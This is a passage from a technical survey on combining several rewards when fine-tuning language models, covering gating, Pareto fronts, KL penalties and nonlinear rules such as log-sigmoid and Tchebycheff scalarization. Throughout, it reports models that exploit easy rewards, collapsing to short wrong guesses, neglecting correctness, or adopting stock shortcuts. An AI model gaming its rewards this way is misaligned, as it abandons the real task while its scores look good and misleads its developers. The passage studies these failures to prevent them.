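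Covariance-based weights also act too slowly to prevent a sudden collapse. On a programming task, where the share of programs passing their tests declined gradually, COVER reduced the decline from 0.141 to 0.090. On a summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their measured coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05. COVER raised the weight on coverage at every step, but coverage ended just as low.

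### Paying for the easy reward only after success

Li and colleagues' alternative, Trust-Anchored Gating, stops paying for the easy reward when the main one is missing. For two rewards, the combined reward is

R = R_main · (1 + λR_easy)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a short correct response earns 1, a long correct response earns 0.5, and a wrong response earns 0 whatever its length. If every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update, so hard prompts no longer train the model to write short guesses. Li and colleagues prove that in their two-reward model, GRPO with this gate converges to honest attempts for any λ above zero, as long as attempts sometimes succeed where the shortcut would fail.

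On the 4-billion-parameter model with the brevity reward, the gate gave a pass@4 of 0.581, close to the 0.634 from training on correctness alone, and shortened responses by 44%. Results were not very sensitive to λ. On the smaller model, λ values from 0.25 to 4 gave single-response accuracies between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone and 0.119 for the sum.

The gate also worked for programming, where the easy reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. With the 4-billion-parameter model, pass@4 was 0.593 for correctness alone, 0.350 for the sum and 0.595 for the gate. The gated model's programs ran about 11% faster than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

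Wrong answers still became shorter, even though the gate gave them no reward for brevity. About 7% of the smaller model's responses were both short and wrong after training on correctness alone, compared with 39% after training with the gate. The model evidently learned to be brief in general, including on problems that needed more work, which may be why accuracy fell slightly.

The gate helps less when training on the plain sum does not collapse. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward for responses under 128 tokens. With the plain sum, the model learned to reason within that limit and kept an accuracy of roughly 0.55 to 0.62. Accuracy was 0.627 with the gate and 0.766 with the correctness reward alone. Most of the loss in accuracy came from rewarding such short solutions, and neither rule could avoid that loss.

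Verma used a smoother gate for the search agent that had neglected correctness. Verma multiplied the other four reward components by F1 · σ(F1), where F1 is the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a partly correct answer earns part of the bonus. Verma reports that the agent then stopped raising its reward at the expense of correctness. This evidence is useful because the task wasn't built to demonstrate the problem, but it comes from one practitioner's runs.

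### Choosing the reward that controls the gate

A gate needs one reward, which Li and colleagues call the anchor, to act as the condition for the others. Developers usually know which reward matters most, but the researchers also propose a way to choose it automatically. They train a copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, and choose the reward whose copy moved least. They reason that exploiting a shortcut changes the model more than learning to solve problems does, because it makes a once rare kind of response dominant.

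The measure of how far each reward moves the model is the per-token KL divergence from the starting model. Measuring in the opposite direction, on the starting model's responses, would miss most of the change, because the starting model almost never produces the new kind of response. In every test, the correctness reward moved the model least, and the easy rewards moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far per token.

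This result depends heavily on dividing by length. In one test, the copy trained on brevity moved 3.47 nats per token and the copy trained on correctness moved 0.29. If their responses averaged 9 and 300 tokens, the total divergences would be about 31 and 87 nats, and the rule would select brevity. The rule could also select a poor anchor when the starting model already satisfies an easy reward, such as one for a format it always follows. Training on that reward would hardly change the model, so the format check would become the anchor. Li and colleagues caution that small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal.

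### Why some models improve on every reward

An easy reward does not always displace a harder one. In Lu and Jiang's main comparison, 18 of the 19 runs with interference used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. Under the same training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model improved on accuracy, clarity and conciseness with eight of the ten methods. The exceptions were the plain weighted sum and a method that failed to learn. With GRPO, even the plain sum caused no interference on this model.

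The pattern varied even among models of similar size. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. In models of similar size from four other families or generations, responses shortened to about 100 tokens and accuracy fell. Qwen2.5's accuracy, for example, fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51.

Yuan and colleagues also found that, with equal weights, their Qwen3 model lost accuracy in mathematics, while DeepSeek-Math 7B improved on all three rewards on average. The DeepSeek model started with an accuracy of only 8.5%, so it had little accuracy to lose and more room to improve.

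Lu and Jiang offer a theoretical explanation based on a lower bound on how strongly training pushes the model toward the best available sum of rewards. The bound is smaller when the starting model assigns little probability to the best response, and training may then stall at a solution that mostly satisfies the easy rewards. Calculating the bound for real language models requires too much computation, so they could not test whether it predicts which models stall this way.

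The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues saw severe collapses in Qwen3 models of similar sizes. In their study, a bare guess received the full brevity reward, and no other reward in the sum encouraged showing any work. Lu and Jiang's clarity reward required visible steps, which made a bare guess less rewarding. The studies also used different problems, token limits and versions of the models. Whether a sum is safe therefore depends on the combination of model, rewards and task, and success with one combination is weak evidence that another will work.

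### From rule-based to learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from rewards that simple programs can check. Li and colleagues designed their easy rewards to conflict or overlap with correctness in known ways. Lu and Jiang used rules for all their rewards except one, a toxicity classifier that gave the model an almost perfect score before training started. These experiments show that combining accurate rewards can harm the main goal, but not how often this happens with the rewards developers use in practice.

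The general-request experiment by Yuan and colleagues is the closest to ordinary training on human preferences. Its three rewards were the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a single reward model, ArmoRM. These scores were highly correlated, so raising one tended to raise the others. Equal weights improved all three, and AMRP added only about half a point. This fits the covariance law, under which no reward can fall to first order when all the covariances are positive.

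The same experiment can't rule out overoptimization, because ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. If training exploited an error that all three scores shared, every number in the comparison would still have gone up.

Learned rewards for less similar qualities can displace each other. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, a readability reward lowered a learned accuracy score, although unequal scales were part of the cause. Differences in difficulty could have a similar effect, for example when a friendly tone is much easier to learn than factual accuracy.

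Small weights may fail less severely with learned rewards. The failure occurs when every response in a group gets the same main reward, which is common with a pass/fail check and rare with a learned score. If a learned correctness reward gives eight wrong answers slightly different scores, those differences remain in the sum, and a small enough weight on brevity still has little effect after standardization. This protects correctness only to the extent that the learned reward scores nearly correct answers above hopeless ones.

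## Trade-offs that no choice of weights can reach

Some of the failures described so far have simple fixes, such as putting more weight on correctness, but some outcomes can't be achieved with any choice of weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, we first assume that the rewards are accurate and share one scale, and that optimization is exact.

### The last point a line touches

Each model corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its average scores on two rewards. The points for all possible models form the attainable set. The Pareto front is the part of the set's edge where raising one reward requires lowering the other.

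A weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ has the same value everywhere on a line with slope −w₁/w₂. Raising the sum moves the line outward, and the best model is at the last point where the line touches the set of achievable reward pairs. Changing the weights tilts the line, so that it last touches the set somewhere else. If the edge of the set has a dent, no choice of weights selects a point inside it, because a point on one side of the dent or the other always has a higher weighted sum.

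Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with scores on two rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is Pareto optimal among the three, since switching to either of the others lowers one score. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights give the third response the highest sum.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options, which score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3) on two rewards. The fourth is Pareto optimal. If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the fourth option's weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.35w. This beats the first option only if w is below 0.46 and the second only if w is above 0.57, so no choice of w makes the fourth option score highest.

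Machine learning papers often present this as a basic flaw of weighted sums. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, illustrated it with 100 runs on an artificial problem, using random weights. For language models, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights "provably" miss the non-convex (dented) parts of a Pareto front. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, make the same argument about fronts that curve inward, where a weighted sum can select only the two endpoints.

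### Random choice removes the dents

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. If it gives the first of the three responses half the time and the second half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), higher on both rewards than (0.4, 0.4). In the four-option example, choosing the first option 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time averages (0.65, 0.35), which beats the option that no weights select.

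The same argument works for any two models. If a biased coin decides which one responds, the average scores lie on the straight line between their two points. A single model can produce the same mixture without a coin, because next-token probabilities can express any distribution over responses. The attainable set therefore contains the line between any two of its points, so it is convex. A convex set has no dents, and every point on its edge has a line that touches the set there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

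Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the attainable set is convex for agents that act repeatedly and choose each action from the current state alone. Such an agent can't remember the result of an earlier coin flip, and researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set could be non-convex.

Qiu and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result for tasks of fixed length, which are closer to writing a response. They describe each agent by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies only have to satisfy linear conditions: they can't be negative, they add up to 1 at each step, and the agent must enter a state as often as it acts there. The possible frequencies therefore form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. Average rewards are linear in the frequencies, so they form a polytope too. This means every Pareto-optimal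 agent maximizes some weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends this analysis to long-run averages. Each corner of the set of possible frequencies corresponds to an agent that never randomizes, and the agents at neighboring corners choose differently in only one state. For a language model, a state would be a prompt plus the text written so far, and the choice would be the next token.

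A limit on KL divergence doesn't create dents in the front either. KL divergence is a convex function of the model's probabilities, so a mixture of two models never has a larger divergence than the weighted average of theirs. If the starting model gives the three responses with equal probability, a model that always gives the first has a divergence of 1.10 nats, as does one that always gives the second. Their even mixture has a divergence of 0.41 nats. The attainable set under any KL limit is therefore convex, and weights can reach its whole front as long as the developer adjusts the penalty coefficient τ to keep the divergence at the limit.

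### Where the common claim goes wrong

Lu, Wang and colleagues base their claim on the fact that a language model's average rewards are a complicated, non-convex function of its parameters. This fact doesn't determine the shape of the set of attainable average rewards. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and gives a response scoring (1, 0) with probability σ(θ) and otherwise one scoring (0, 1). Its average rewards are σ(θ) and 1 − σ(θ). Neither is a convex function of θ, yet the attainable points form a straight line. Non-convexity in the parameters can make the best model hard to find, as in the collapses that persisted after the easy reward was gone, but it doesn't put that model out of reach.

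Their experiments don't settle the matter. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared two new methods with three settings of fixed weights. The first method multiplies the whole weighted sum by a factor that grows when the model reaches a new Pareto-optimal result. With GRPO and half the weight on accuracy, average accuracy was 0.850 with this method and 0.832 without it. But the factor leaves the relative weights unchanged, and standard GRPO cancels it when dividing by the group's standard deviation. The difference may therefore be noise between runs, and it can't show that the fixed weights couldn't reach the better result.

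The second method does change the relative weights during training, and it produced better results than all three fixed settings. Lu, Wang and colleagues also suggest that some rewards stop improving early, and that training with fixed weights continues to optimize them anyway. This would explain the better results without dents in the Pareto front, and it fits the evidence on easy and hard rewards better than dents do.

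Gu and colleagues have a stronger case, because their diagram shows individual responses in a dataset. A developer who picks training examples by weighted sum will never pick the one that scores (0.4, 0.4). Gu and colleagues instead pick the examples closest to a line that starts at the best possible score on every reward and points in a direction set by the user's preferences. For two equally important rewards that run from 0 to 1, this line starts at (1, 1) and passes through (0.4, 0.4), so their method would choose the response with that score.

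### Ties and sensitive weights

The weights that reach a given trade-off may be hard for a developer to find, even when they exist. Lu, Herman and Yu give an example in which an agent moves randomly between two states and has two possible actions in each. Three of its four fixed strategies are Pareto optimal, with total discounted rewards of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the first of these strategies has the highest weighted sum when w is below 1/6, the second when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third when w is above 1/2.

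Every other point on the front is a mixture of two neighboring strategies. Reaching one requires a weight of exactly 1/6 or 1/2. At that weight, all mixtures of the two strategies have the same weighted sum, so the weight doesn't determine which one training produces. For the same reason, Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, a nonlinear rule for combining rewards.

A weight of zero causes another kind of tie. In a second example by Qiu and colleagues, one option scores (0.8, 0.2) and another scores (0.8, 0.7). Training on the first reward alone could end at either option, but any positive weight on the second reward selects the better one.

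Ties matter less when prompts differ. Suppose that on each prompt the model can gain either some helpfulness or some brevity. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the model's choice only on prompts where the ratio of the possible gains is between 0.67 and 1.5. As the weight rises, the choice changes on a few prompts at a time, so the average rewards move gradually along the front.

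A KL penalty removes ties even on a single prompt, because the exact solution is unique. Lu, Herman and Yu prove a similar result for any strongly concave term added to the reward. They use entropy, which rewards randomness. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, a stronger entropy term made training faster and steadier, but the strongest one lowered final performance.

The outcome can still be very sensitive to the weights. Suppose the starting model gives the responses scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. With weights w and 1 − w, training raises or lowers the probability of the first response to σ((2w − 1)/τ):

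| Weight on the first reward | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 45% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 48% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 52% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 55% | 88% | 100% |

With a weak penalty, almost the entire trade-off happens while w is within a few hundredths of 0.5. As weight moves from the second reward to the first, the average of r₁ minus the average of r₂ grows at a rate of Var(r₁ − r₂)/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty and the variance is over the trained model's current responses. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that the speed of movement along the front is proportional to the same ratio, and uses this to explain why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes.

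Their method measures the gaps between neighboring outcomes and adjusts the weights to make those gaps more even. They tested it by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for factual faithfulness. The largest gap was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with adjusted weights, although the second figure varied widely between batches of test prompts.

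Jiang and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of models trained at the two ends of the front. They measured the area of reward combinations that each set of models could match or beat. The averaged models covered about a fifth of the area covered by models trained with evenly spaced reward weights. The convexity argument is about mixing two models' responses, so it gives no guarantee for averaging their parameters.

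### Models too small to represent a mixture

Convexity depends on being able to mix solutions. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that can't be mixed. A linear network predicts k quantities from the same input through a shared layer of q units. If q is at least k, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can, and the Pareto front is a single point. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the shared layer. With one unit, the attainable set consists of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and a Pareto-optimal point can lie in a valley where several of them meet.

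A small case shows what a weighted sum misses. Suppose there are three equally large tasks, the ideal predictions for each pair have a correlation of −0.2, and the shared layer has one unit. The table gives the share of each task's learnable variation that different networks capture:

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best balanced network | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Network that neglects task 3 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
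| Network that favors task 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Random choice among three networks, each neglecting a different task | 40% | 40% | 40% |

No choice of weights selects the balanced network, even though no other single network beats it on every task. Its weighted sum is 36% for any weights that add up to 1. The weighted sums of the three networks that each neglect one task average 40%, so at least one of them always does better. Choosing among those three at random gives an average of 40% on every task, and Hu and colleagues propose this kind of randomization as a remedy.

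Language models differ from this setting because their rewards usually score the same response, so extra capacity doesn't remove a real conflict, such as between brevity and completeness. They also sample their responses randomly by design and have far more capacity than a single shared unit. A model might still be unable to represent a particular mixture, especially if training adjusts only a few parameters. In that case, a developer could send each request to one of two models at random.

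### Goals that apply to each response

Mixing responses improves the average rewards, but a user reads one response at a time. Suppose the first reward measures helpfulness and the second measures safety. The response scoring (1, 0) is thorough but dangerous, the one scoring (0, 1) is a refusal, and the one scoring (0.4, 0.4) is a cautious partial answer. An even mixture of the first two averages 0.5 on both rewards, but every response it gives is either dangerous or useless.

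If the quality of a response is the lower of its two scores, the first two responses have quality 0 and the third has quality 0.4. The best model always gives the third response, but its average rewards of (0.4, 0.4) lie inside the front. Moving along the front can't reach this model, because average rewards don't determine average quality. Negative weights on both rewards would select the third response here, but they would favor a response scoring (0, 0) even more if there were one.

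Training on the sum then lowers quality without any error in the rewards. Suppose the starting model gives each response a third of the time, and both weights are 0.5:

| Penalty coefficient τ | Average of each reward | Third response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.467 | 33% | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.484 | 16% | 0.062 |
| 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.3% | 0.001 |

Both rewards rise while quality falls, just as in overoptimization. To detect the problem, the developer would have to look at both scores of each response together, because average helpfulness and average safety, checked separately, would not reveal it.

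Maximizing the lower of two averages is a different goal, and weights can help achieve it. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to find them. The method calculates the highest attainable weighted sum for each set of weights, then selects the weights that make this highest sum lowest. For the three responses, the highest sum is the larger of w and 1 − w, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0.5. Each average under the even mixture is also 0.5. Several policies still tie for the highest sum at these weights, but a KL penalty can break the tie. Luo and Pappas prove more generally, for costs instead of rewards, that any goal that always improves as an average cost falls has its optimum on the front. Reaching it may require mixing as many fixed strategies as there are costs.

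### When the best model lies inside the front

Suppose that each reward is only a proxy, and that true quality is highest when both rewards are at their proxy points. If some model scores above both points, its weighted sum is higher than the best model's for any positive weights, so unlimited optimization overshoots. Changing the weights only moves the result along the front of the proxy rewards, and the best model lies inside that front.

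A KL penalty can bring the result back from that front. With two rewards, the developer has two settings to adjust, the ratio of the weights and the value of τ, which might seem enough to hit any pair of targets. Whether it is depends on the correlation between the rewards. For normally distributed scores, the earlier shift formula Σw/τ can be solved for the weights:

w/τ = Σ⁻¹ · (target shifts).

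A sum with nonnegative weights can reach the target only if no entry on the right is negative.

Take two rewards with unit variances, a correlation of 0.8 and proxy points at rises of 2 and 1 standard deviations. The formula gives

w₁/τ = (2 − 0.8 · 1)/0.36 = 1.2/0.36 ≈ 3.3

w₂/τ = (1 − 0.8 · 2)/0.36 = −0.6/0.36 ≈ −1.7.

The weights must be in the ratio 1.2 to −0.6. The second weight is negative because raising the first reward by 2 also raises the second by 1.6, well past its proxy point. A weight of zero would not prevent this, so training has to push the second reward down.

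Reaching the target takes a divergence of 2.5 nats. At the same divergence, training on the first reward alone raises the two rewards by 2.24 and 1.79, both above the target values. The target therefore lies inside the front even for a budget of exactly 2.5 nats.

For two rewards with equal variances, positive targets and a positive correlation ρ, nonnegative weights can reach both targets if and only if the smaller target is at least ρ times the larger. At ρ = 0.8, the larger target can be at most 25% above the smaller. If the correlation is zero or negative, nonnegative weights can reach any pair of positive targets. It is therefore hardest to stop two rewards at separate proxy points when they are strongly positively correlated.

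How much a developer loses by keeping the weights nonnegative depends on the shape of true quality. Let a and b be the rises in the two rewards, and let the gain in quality be 4a − a² + 2b − b², which peaks at a = 2 and b = 1. With the best τ for each choice of weights, the results are:

| Weights | Rise in the two rewards | KL divergence | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and −0.6 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 2.5 nats | 5.00 |
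| 1 and 0 | 1.71 and 1.37 | 1.5 nats | 4.78 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.50 and 1.50 | 1.25 nats | 4.50 |

The negative weight adds little here. It matters much more if the second reward measures something that should not rise at all, such as length. A length penalty is a negative weight on such a reward. For example, if the gain is 4a − a² − 4b², the best result is 4, at a = 2 and b = 0, and reaching it requires weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8. With nonnegative weights, the best result is 1.12, from training on the first reward alone and stopping early.

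A fixed negative weight is also riskier, because it relies on an accurate estimate of the correlation. Suppose the developer in the table's example sets the weights and τ for a correlation of 0.8, but the true correlation is 0.5. The weights of 1.2 and −0.6 then raise the first reward by 2.5 and leave the second unchanged, and the gain drops from 5.00 to 3.75. With weights of 1 and 0, the gain is 4.89, slightly higher than at a correlation of 0.8. Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method reduces this risk by adjusting the weights during training.

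## Combining rewards by rules other than a sum

Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training and Yuan and colleagues' AMRP both change the weights during training, but at any given step they apply the same weights to every response. A nonlinear rule can instead make each reward's weight depend on the response's own scores.

### How much a reward counts at each response

Let f be the rule that combines a response's scores r₁, …, r_K into one score. The derivative of f with respect to rⱼ, here called the marginal weight of reward j, is how fast the combined score rises with rⱼ. Multiplying the marginal weight by the reward's standard deviation gives the reward's effective weight at that response.

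In a weighted sum, the marginal weight of reward j is always wⱼ. A helpfulness reward with a weight of 1 adds as much to the total when it rises from 5 to 6 as when it rises from −1 to 0, even if its proxy point is 4. It also adds as much for a wrong answer as for a correct one. Verma, whose search agent exploited this, writes that the sum "describes a good agent without requiring one".

The local covariance law of Lu and Jiang holds for any combined score, so a small training step changes reward m by about Cov(r_m, f)/τ. If the scores are jointly normal, a standard result called Stein's lemma expresses this covariance in terms of average marginal weights:

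Δr_m ≈ [Cov(r_m, r₁) · E(∂f/∂r₁) + … + Cov(r_m, r_K) · E(∂f/∂r_K)]/τ.

The step changes the rewards as a weighted sum would, but with the average marginal weights instead of fixed ones. These averages change as training raises the scores. As with sums, no rule can raise a reward more than optimizing that reward alone would at the same KL divergence.

### A weight that fades above a reference score

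Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before adding:

R = log σ(r₁ − c₁) + … + log σ(r_K − c_K),

where cⱼ is the score that reward j gives to a reference response to the same prompt. The marginal weight of reward j is 1 − σ(rⱼ − cⱼ). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a person would prefer the reference. It is 0.95 when the response scores 3 points below the reference, 0.5 when the two are level, 0.12 at 2 points above and 0.007 at 5 points above.

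The formula follows from defining a good response as one that a person would prefer to the reference. A response is good with probability σ(r − c). If the developer wants the starting model's responses, restricted to the good ones, then by Bayes' rule the new probability of each response is proportional to p₀(y) · σ(r − c). The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(R/τ), so at τ = 1 the two match if R = log σ(r − c). A smaller τ raises σ(r − c) to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, for example, the model favors responses that ten independent judges would all prefer to the reference.

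When responses are judged on several qualities, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. The separate rewards don't determine how likely this is, because they don't measure how the judgments depend on each other. Wang and colleagues assume that the judgments of a given response are independent. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add up, so the sum of the transformed rewards represents a logical AND. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses under this assumption.

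Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward at τ = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Few readers would notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

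For two rewards, compare a response that scores (5, 0) with one that scores (2, 2), with both references at 0:

| Rule | Score of (5, 0) | Score of (2, 2) | Marginal weights at (5, 0) | Marginal weights at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 | tied |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.70 | −0.25 | 0.007 and 0.5 | 0.12 and 0.12 |

The sum ranks the first response higher, and the other two rules rank the second higher. If the 5 comes from exploiting an error in the first reward, the exploit adds the full 5 to the sum and nothing to the minimum. It adds at most 0.69 to the log-sigmoid sum, however far the first reward rises above 0.

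### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using separate 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first tested each reward alone. At every KL divergence, models trained on the transformed reward did better than those trained on the raw one, according to both a larger reward model's scores and a larger PaLM 2 model's judgments.

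At about the same KL divergence, training on the transformed reward produced fewer very low and very high scores. It also reduced two known shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to write lists, and models trained on the raw harmlessness reward tended to recommend a therapist, doctor or lawyer regardless of the question.

Equal KL divergence is the right basis for comparing the transformed and untransformed rewards. The transformed reward gives the model less to gain from diverging from the starting model, so for helpfulness it needed smaller penalty coefficients, about 0.02 to 0.14 instead of 0.09 to 0.29, to reach a similar range of divergences. At an equal coefficient, the transformed run would have looked safer partly because it had diverged less.

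To test the combination, they compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. A response counted as a success if the larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better under PPO and best-of-n with up to 191 samples. Its advantage was clear even at small KL divergences, where models had little chance to exploit errors, so most of the early gain probably came from balancing the two qualities. At large divergences, the raw sum's results declined and the gap widened.

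The measure of success favors the transformed sum because, like that sum, it requires a response to be good on both qualities. The larger reward model also learned from the same comparisons as the rewards used in training, so it may have shared some of their errors.

### Dependence on the reference

The reference values, rather than fixed weights, set the balance between the rewards. Lowering the reference for helpfulness reduces the marginal weight on helpfulness at any given score, which gives harmlessness relatively more influence on training. If helpfulness is 3 points above its reference and harmlessness is 1 point below, their marginal weights are 0.05 and 0.73.

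If a reference is too high, the transform has almost no effect, since it is nearly a straight line for rewards far below the reference. In the example with (5, 0) and (2, 2), raising both references above about 4.2 makes the first response win again, as under the plain sum. With both references at −10, the two responses differ by only about 0.00003, so training with a KL penalty barely favors one over the other.

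Wang and colleagues used canned refusals as the reference for harmlessness. They used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt for helpfulness alone, and lower percentiles for the combination. Using 0 as the reference on every prompt did worse than the raw reward, because the rewards' zero points are arbitrary. None of these references is a measured proxy point. If a reward's proxy point lies below its reference, the transformed reward keeps increasing at least half as fast as the raw reward until well after true quality has started to fall.

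The log-sigmoid transform did less well in a later test. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on a single learned reward, then measured how often a judge preferred its responses to the starting model's, correcting for length. The win rate was 0.1% with the raw reward and 47.6% with the log-sigmoid transform, which again used an 85th percentile as its reference. The transform prevented a collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. The best method reached 70.8% using the plain sigmoid σ(r − c), where c came from a reference response.

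Fu and colleagues, who tested only single rewards, argue that the plain sigmoid makes PPO more stable because it is bounded at both ends. But the bounds also make it a poor way to combine rewards. Its marginal weight is largest at the reference and shrinks in both directions, so a reward far below the reference hardly counts. A sum of two sigmoids is the same for (5, −5) as for (0, 0), while a sum of log-sigmoids is much higher for (0, 0).

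They also found that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO than with PPO, and suggest this is because GRPO has no second model to destabilize. GRPO's normalization may be another reason. When every response in a group is far above the reference, the transformed scores differ very little, but dividing them by their standard deviation makes the differences large again. Saturation then no longer stops training, although it still changes how much the rewards count relative to each other.

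When rewards are pass/fail, a transform of this kind only produces another weighted sum with different weights, because each reward still has just two values. Such a transform would therefore not have prevented the collapses in which models learned to give short guesses.

### The minimum and Tchebycheff scalarization

Taking the minimum of the rewards puts a marginal weight of 1 on the lowest reward and 0 on the rest. As with worst-case ensembles, the rewards need a common scale, or the one that generally gives the lowest scores will determine the result.

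Tchebycheff scalarization deals with scale by measuring shortfalls. Qiu and colleagues define it for a model's average rewards. Let Vᵢ be the average of reward i, Vᵢ* the highest average any model can reach, and λᵢ the importance of the reward. Apart from a tiny constant, the developer minimizes

max over i of λᵢ(Vᵢ* − Vᵢ).

Another rule is to minimize the largest weighted shortfall, where a reward's shortfall is how far its average falls below the best average it could reach. Suppose one response scores (0.2, 0.8) on two rewards, another scores (0.8, 0.2), and the model can mix them. The best possible average for each reward is then 0.8. If the rewards are equally important, the rule selects the even mixture, which averages (0.5, 0.5) and falls 0.3 short on both. If the first reward is twice as important, its shortfall must be half the other's, which gives (0.6, 0.4). The rule selects a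 single mixture for each choice of importance, whereas a weighted sum of the averages can reach these mixtures only when its weights are equal, and then every mixture ties.

The maximum of the weighted shortfalls equals the largest value of w₁λ₁(V₁* − V₁) + … + w_Kλ_K(V_K* − V_K) over all nonnegative weights w that add up to 1. Qiu and colleagues use this to turn the problem into optimizing a series of weighted sums. Their algorithm alternates between improving the model on the current sum and shifting weight toward the rewards with the largest shortfalls. It also has to learn an extra policy for each reward to estimate Vᵢ*.

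The rule can favor an even mixture of dangerous answers and refusals when applied to average rewards, as in the earlier example, but it favors the cautious partial answer when applied to each response separately.

The minimum also doesn't change when any reward except the lowest improves, so (1, 1) and (1, 5) tie. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization removes these ties by replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so every reward has some weight.

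Lu and Jiang tested the smooth version alongside other methods on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it ended with an accuracy of 0.44, compared with about 0.36 for the plain sum. This was still at least 0.10 below its peak, so shifting weight to the weakest reward reduced the interference but did not prevent it. Its responses were also three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, which ended with an accuracy of 0.42.

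Ignoring all but the lowest reward also weakens the training signal. If two rewards are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, each has a correlation of 0.71 with their sum but only 0.61 with their minimum. A small step on the minimum therefore raises each reward less than a step of the same size on the sum.

The problem is worse with pass/fail rewards, where the minimum is 1 only if every check passes. Suppose a rubric has ten independent criteria and a response meets each with probability 0.7. Only 2.8% of responses meet all ten, and 63% of groups of 16 contain no such response. Those groups give GRPO no training signal, even though some responses in them meet more criteria than others. In Li and colleagues' experiments with two pass/fail rewards, training on the minimum failed in three of four settings.

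### Penalizing the spread among rewards

Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO), the method of Montero and colleagues, lies between the mean and the minimum. It first standardizes each reward within the group, as GDPO does, which gives scores Z₁, …, Z_M. It then combines them as

A = −(1/k) · log(average of exp(−kZⱼ)).

Hahami and colleagues derived this formula for ensembles, with 1/β in place of k. Here it combines rewards for different qualities. A small k gives roughly the mean (GDPO's rule) minus a penalty on the variance among the rewards, and a large k gives roughly the minimum.

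The marginal weight of reward j is exp(−kZⱼ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all rewards. If a response scores 1 on one standardized reward and −1 on another, the weights are 27% and 73% at k = 0.5, and 2% and 98% at k = 2. The weights are always positive, but an explicit variance penalty can make them negative. If the total is the mean minus the variance, raising a reward lowers the total once that reward is more than half a point above the response's average.

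Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 300 steps on their medical rubrics, with a language model as judge. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training and measured quality on HealthBench. The table shows averages over five runs, for each run's best checkpoint and for its last:

| Rule | 3B, best | 3B, last | 7B, best | 7B, last | 14B, best | 14B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
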